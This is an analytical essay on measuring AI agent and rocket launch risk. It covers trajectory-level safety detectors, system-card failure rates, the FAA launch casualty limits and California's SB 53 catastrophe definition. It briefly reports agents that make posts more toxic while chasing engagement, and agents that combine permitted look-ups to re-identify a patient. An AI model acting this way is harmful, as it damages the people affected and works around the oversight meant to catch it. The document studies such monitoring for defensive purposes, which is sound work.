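Some harms come from a combination of steps that are each harmless alone. Suppose an agent looks up the age and postcode of an anonymous patient, then a date of admission, and then a local news report about an accident. Each look-up is permitted, but together they identify the patient. If a scorer gives each look-up a cost of 0.4, the total is 1.2, the same as for three unrelated look-ups. No threshold on the total can separate the two tasks, and neither can an alarm for single high-cost steps.

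Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, call such evidence compositional. They say step-by-step checks also tend to miss evidence that is sparse (a few telling steps among many harmless ones) or delayed (an early step whose consequences appear much later). In their detector, which is unrelated to Low and Kumar's similarly named TRACES, one language model reads the full trajectory and condenses the evidence into 16 learned vectors. A second model reads the full trajectory together with these vectors and estimates the probability that the trajectory is unsafe. Training requires only one label per trajectory, safe or unsafe.

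With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, TRACE classified 91.6% of trajectories correctly on one benchmark, ASSEBench. MAGE, a competing method that updates a written memory as the task proceeds, reached 83.1%. On R-Judge, which has shorter trajectories, the gap was under 1 percentage point. In a separate test, as the texts got longer, TRACE's safety rate fell from 79% to 76% and MAGE's from 78% to 55%. MAGE has to select what to store in memory before later steps show which details matter.

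Failure probability and expected cost are equal if each unsafe trajectory receives a single cost of 1 at the end, as with the chemical tank. Judging whole trajectories is therefore no reason to prefer failure probability. It matters because the label can depend on everything the agent has done. A step-by-step score can use this information too if the scorer is given the earlier steps. The third look-up then counts as the violation, because the state includes the information the agent already has. TAS gives its language-model scorer some of this context, but its fixed rules check only the current call.

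Judging a trajectory after it finishes is also too late to stop a payment or recover a leaked file. Hong and colleagues leave detecting harm during a task to future work. On ASSEBench, the Qwen3-8B version missed about one in eight unsafe trajectories.

Harm can also build up without an attacker. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite a social media post to attract more engagement. With GPT-4, the posts became more toxic over successive rewrites in 76% of runs. Under LCO, the model lists safety rules before it starts, then generates and combines several candidate posts, favouring safe ones. This lowered the figure to 37%.

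An additive cost suits this problem because ten slightly toxic posts do more harm than one, and no particular post marks the moment of failure. Wan and colleagues accordingly describe the aim as choosing each action for its reward minus its side effects. But they measure the share of runs in which toxicity trends upward, which is neither a total nor a failure probability. This measure leaves out a run in which every post is equally toxic, even if the posts are very toxic.

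### Per action, per task or per deployment

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. A system card's rate of improper actions could be a share of actions, tasks or whole deployments, and the same percentage means something very different in each case. Suppose the rate is 0.1%, each task takes 50 actions and each deployment covers 1,000 tasks.

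| What the 0.1% counts | Expected number of tasks with an improper action, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Improper actions, as a share of all actions | 10 to 500 |
| Tasks with at least one improper action | 10 |
| Deployments with at least one improper action | 0.01 to 10 |

The ranges reflect how improper actions might be clustered within tasks. In the first row, the figure is 10 if every action in a bad task is improper, and 500 if no task contains more than one improper action. A reader can narrow the range only if the developer also reports the average number of improper actions per bad task.

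A failure rate per task is enough to calculate the expected number of tasks with a failure, whether or not the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure also depends on how the failures are related. For 10,000 tasks with a 0.1% failure rate each, that chance could be as low as 0.1% if one shared flaw causes every failure, or almost 100% if the failures are independent. The expected number is enough for an agent that sometimes sends a badly worded email, but the operator of an agent that could destroy a company's records also needs to know the chance of at least one failure.

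The choice of test tasks matters as much as the choice of unit. GPT-4o with TAS failed in 3.9% of the AgentDojo tasks that included an attack. If attackers targeted one real task in a thousand with similar methods, attacks would succeed in about 4 tasks out of 100,000. That figure would exclude failures that happen without an attacker, such as the increasingly toxic posts.

Detection errors can also make a low failure rate look much higher. Suppose 100 of 100,000 tasks are unsafe, and a detector catches 87% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags 87 unsafe tasks and 4,995 safe ones, which suggests a failure rate of about 5% when the true rate is 0.1%. A developer would have to check the flagged tasks by hand to correct this, and would still not find the 13 unsafe tasks the detector missed.

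## Rocket launch rules and AI law: expected casualties or the chance of a catastrophe

A failed rocket launch may hurt nobody or a thousand people, so the chance of failure alone does not measure how dangerous a launch is. US safety rules for commercial launches limit both the expected number of casualties and several probabilities of harm. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe by its size but sets no limit on how likely one may be.

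### The limits for one launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and reentries under rules called Part 450. The main limits are in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A casualty is a person who dies or suffers a serious injury.

| What the rule limits | Who or what it protects | Limit per launch |
|---|---|---|
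| Expected number of casualties | The public | 0.0001 |
| Expected number of casualties | Staff of neighbouring operations | 0.0002 |
| Probability of becoming a casualty | Any one member of the public | 1 in a million |
| Probability of becoming a casualty | Any one member of neighbouring staff | 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | Aircraft | 1 in a million |
| Probability of losing its function | A critical asset | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 10,000 for a critical payload) |

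The limits on expected casualties are cost budgets, with a cost of 1 for each casualty. The limits on risk to one person are limits on failure probability, where failure means harm to that person. The textbook chapter *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* explains that individual risk always lies between 0 and 1, while collective risk is usually an average number of casualties.

The expected number of casualties is the sum of everyone's individual probabilities, but a launch can meet either limit while exceeding the other. If a launch gives each of a million people a one-in-a-billion chance of injury, each person's risk is a thousandth of the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.001, ten times the collective limit. If it instead endangers only one farmer, who has a 1 in 20,000 chance of injury, the expected number of casualties is half the collective limit, but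 the farmer's risk is 50 times the individual limit.

The collective limit also limits the chance that anyone gets hurt, though the rule doesn't do so directly. The chance of at least k casualties can't be more than the expected number divided by k. A launch that meets the limit therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting any member of the public on the ground, and at most a 1 in 10 million chance of hurting 1,000 or more.

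### Two launches with the same expected casualties

The navigating robot could enter an obstacle many times in one run. In the next example, each rocket launch has at most one accident, so the two targets can differ only if accidents vary in severity.

| | Launch A | Launch B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Casualties in an accident | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected casualties | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
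| Average number of accidents in 10 million launches | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average number of casualties in 10 million launches | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both launches exactly meet the collective limit. Launch B is a thousandth as likely to fail as A, but its accident would be a thousand times worse. A regulator who looks only at expected casualties can't tell a series of small accidents from one disaster. If the regulator looked only at failure probability instead, they would rate B a thousand times safer and miss that its accident could overwhelm every hospital in the area.

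The limit on individual risk may not distinguish A from B either. If A's accident would injure one person, equally likely to be any of 1,000, and B's would injure all 1,000, each person has a 1 in 10 million chance of injury in both cases.

The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021) gives catastrophe aversion as a reason to treat B as worse, meaning that society is less willing to tolerate one accident with ten casualties than ten accidents with one casualty each. An expected cost can reflect this by giving large accidents extra weight. For example, if the cost is the square of the number of casualties, A's expected cost stays at 0.0001 and B's rises to 0.1. But a regulator who used this cost would accept 99 single-casualty accidents to prevent one accident with ten casualties, which would be hard to justify to the 99 victims.

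### Assuming that the rocket fails

The FAA uses a separate requirement instead. In each phase of flight, an operator must protect people in areas it does not control against a "high consequence event". It has three options:

- be ready to abort the flight, for example by cutting the engines or destroying the rocket
- show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 casualties on average
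- demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough

The 0.001 limit applies to conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort*, a 2019 paper, presents this measure as a replacement for the old requirement that every guided expendable rocket carry a highly reliable flight safety system.

The conditional figure is the expected number of casualties from a failure divided by the probability of that failure. Suppose two rockets each have 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, all from one kind of failure. If the first rocket fails this way in one launch in five, its conditional figure is 0.0005, which is within the limit of 0.001. If the second fails this way in one launch in 1,000, its figure is 0.1, a hundred times the limit. The more reliable rocket exceeds the limit because each of its failures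 causes more casualties on average, perhaps because it flies over a city.

SpARC, a rulemaking committee that advises the FAA, objects that the measure ignores the probability of failure, so even a very reliable reentry vehicle breaks the limit if it has to fly over populated land. Operators cannot realistically demonstrate reliability instead, because FAA guidance calls for the equivalent of 87,000 failure-free flights, and the agency had licensed only about 900 launches and 54 reentries. SpARC would rather require operators to show that the risk of a high consequence event is "extremely remote".

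However, ignoring the probability of failure is useful when the estimate might be wrong. If an operator puts the chance of failure at one in a million and it is really one in a thousand, its figure for expected casualties is a thousand times too low, but the conditional figure, which assumes the failure happens, doesn't change.

The conditional figure is still an average over where the debris lands, so it can also be the same for launches A and B. Suppose the rocket breaks up in 1% of launches. A break-up then has a 1 in 100 chance of causing one casualty in A, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 1,000 casualties in B. The conditional figure is 0.01 for both, ten times the limit, so both operators would probably have to rely on flight abort.

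### Proposed changes to the launch rules

The FAA proposed three changes to this protection on 9 November 2026, as Jspace News reported in *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). The changes are not in force, and the public can comment until 9 December.

One proposal would give the operator of a vehicle that falls from orbit without control an alternative to calculating conditional expected casualties. The operator could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to rule out a single event expected to cause multiple casualties. This test would depend on the size of the worst event rather than on an average. The FAA argues that the fragments would spread over very large, mostly sparsely populated areas.

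Another proposal would let operators switch off the ability to abort for one phase of flight and switch it back on for a later one.

The remaining proposal relies more on an average. Flight abort rules must keep conditional expected casualties at or below 0.01 when a rocket leaves its planned path. Some applicants calculated one figure for aborted flights and another for flights that strayed too far, and the FAA wants the two averaged into one. Suppose 99% of such failures end in an abort with 0.002 expected casualties, and 1% in a stray flight with 0.5. The average is about 0.007, which meets the limit, although the figure for stray flights is 50 times the limit.

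The FAA also corrected six errors in its space regulations on 9 November, without changing any obligations. In October, the US Department of Transportation described five other proposals in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*, including electronic applications and fewer duplicate analyses. None of these changes alters the limits in the table above. The department plans a larger overhaul in 2027, according to its November announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*.

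SpARC wants the FAA to reconsider the limits themselves, which match those that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago. The limits apply to each launch, so the total risk they allow grows with the number of launches. The FAA suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry, but not all of SpARC's members agreed. However, Head (2026) reported in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* that the agency has dropped a rolling limit on the risk to aircraft from debris.

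### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

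The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

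The Act as passed sets no tolerated probability. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude some risks but don't specify whether a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 is acceptable. The Act also sets no period over which to count catastrophes, though it requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and, normally, to send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months.

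Large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks, in which they set their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that honestly reported a 5% annual chance of catastrophe might break its own framework, but it would not exceed any numerical limit in the Act.

The definition refers to a single incident, so harm does not add up across incidents. A model could contribute to 50 deaths in each of 100 separate incidents, 5,000 in all, without any incident reaching the threshold. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills millions both count as catastrophic. The Act addresses some smaller harms by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury.

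New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in 2025, did refer to likelihood. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that RAISE required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In the ordinary sense of "probable", that would exclude a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, even though this is a far higher risk than the launch rules would allow.

### Turning the definition into a failure limit

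A law could set a failure limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that a developer's models materially contribute to at least one such incident in any calendar year. Legislators would have to choose the probability and the period, and decide whether the limit covers a model, a developer or the whole industry. If five developers each ran the maximum permitted risk for 20 years, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%.

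They would also have to say what "materially contribute" means for a probability. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1% chance of carrying out a large attack without a model's help and a 1.5% chance with it. A limit could apply to the full 1.5% or only to the 0.5 percentage points that the model adds.

Finally, the law would need a way to check the estimates. The launch rules require a statistically valid analysis whose results are consistent with, or more cautious than, past accidents and tests. Engineers can model falling debris, but the chance that someone will use an AI model to build a weapon depends on people's decisions, and such a small probability would be very hard to verify.

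### The case for counting expected harm

Expected harm takes severity into account and includes harms below the threshold. Suppose an AI developer can afford only one of two safeguards:

| Safeguard | Deaths if the incident happens | Chance without safeguard | Chance with safeguard | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard 1 | 60 | 2% | 1% | 0.6 |
| Safeguard 2 | 1 million | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4,000 |

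Safeguard 1 lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 percentage point and safeguard 2 by about 0.4 points, so a developer minimising failure probability would choose safeguard 1, though almost everyone else would choose safeguard 2.

One objection to expected harm is that it can depend almost entirely on the most extreme and least understood events. If an event would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of it adds 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance adds 8. No available test could distinguish between these probabilities, so a developer could get almost any total by choosing a convenient estimate. The chance of exceeding 50 casualties is also hard to estimate, but an error in the probability of extinction hardly affects it.

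### The case for limiting the chance of a catastrophe

Supporters of a failure limit argue that no number of good outcomes makes up for an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of $1 trillion but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe priced at $50 trillion. The expected loss is $500 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the system passes a simple cost-benefit test. It would still be prohibited under a rule that limits the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, however large the benefits.

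But a limit on expected harm could forbid it too. The launch rules cap expected casualties regardless of the satellite's value. Any separate limit on harm, whether it caps expected harm or the chance of failure, stops benefits from offsetting that harm. A limit on the chance of failure also stops developers from offsetting a higher chance of catastrophe with fewer small accidents, which a single budget for all expected harm allows.

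A limit on the probability of failure also doesn't require putting a number on how bad the catastrophe would be, and there is no agreed number for human extinction. Counting 8 billion deaths leaves out all future generations, and including them could make the cost a million times higher. Treating the cost as infinite doesn't work either, because a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-two chance of extinction would both have an infinite expected cost. Any finite limit on expected cost would then forbid all risk of extinction, and the developer could not use expected cost to tell which system was safer.

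If the catastrophe is the only harm counted in the budget, the budget divided by the catastrophe's assigned cost is a limit on its probability, as in the example of the exploding plant. A regulator can therefore set that limit directly, without choosing a budget or a cost. The cost matters by itself only when other harms count toward the same budget.

Critics can reply that choosing a probability also implies a price, as it did for the Mars lander. Suppose a regulator allows an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 because the stricter limit would cost $1 billion a year. The regulator is then acting as if avoiding the catastrophe were worth at most about $11 trillion. Similarly, SB 53 sets thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion of damage, which works out to $20 million per casualty, although the law doesn't present this as a price. The launch rules avoid that comparison by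 setting separate limits for people and critical assets.

### Limits for several sizes of catastrophe

A regulator could make a failure limit reflect severity by setting stricter limits for larger events. Suppose the probability of at least k deaths must not exceed c/k, where c is the limit for one death or more. The expected number of deaths is the sum of these probabilities over every k, so it is at most

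c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M),

where M is the largest possible number of deaths. Even if M is 8 billion, the sum in brackets is only about 23. These limits therefore keep expected deaths below about 23c without putting a price on anything. A single limit at 50 deaths gives no such protection, because every event above the threshold could be an extinction.

This limit is hard to apply to the largest events. If c is 1 in 10,000, the limit on the probability of an event that kills everyone is 1 in 80 trillion, and no developer could show that its system meets it. For events that large, a regulator might do better to use the FAA's conditional approach, assuming that the AI system fails and requiring the developer to show that the failure could not do that much damage.
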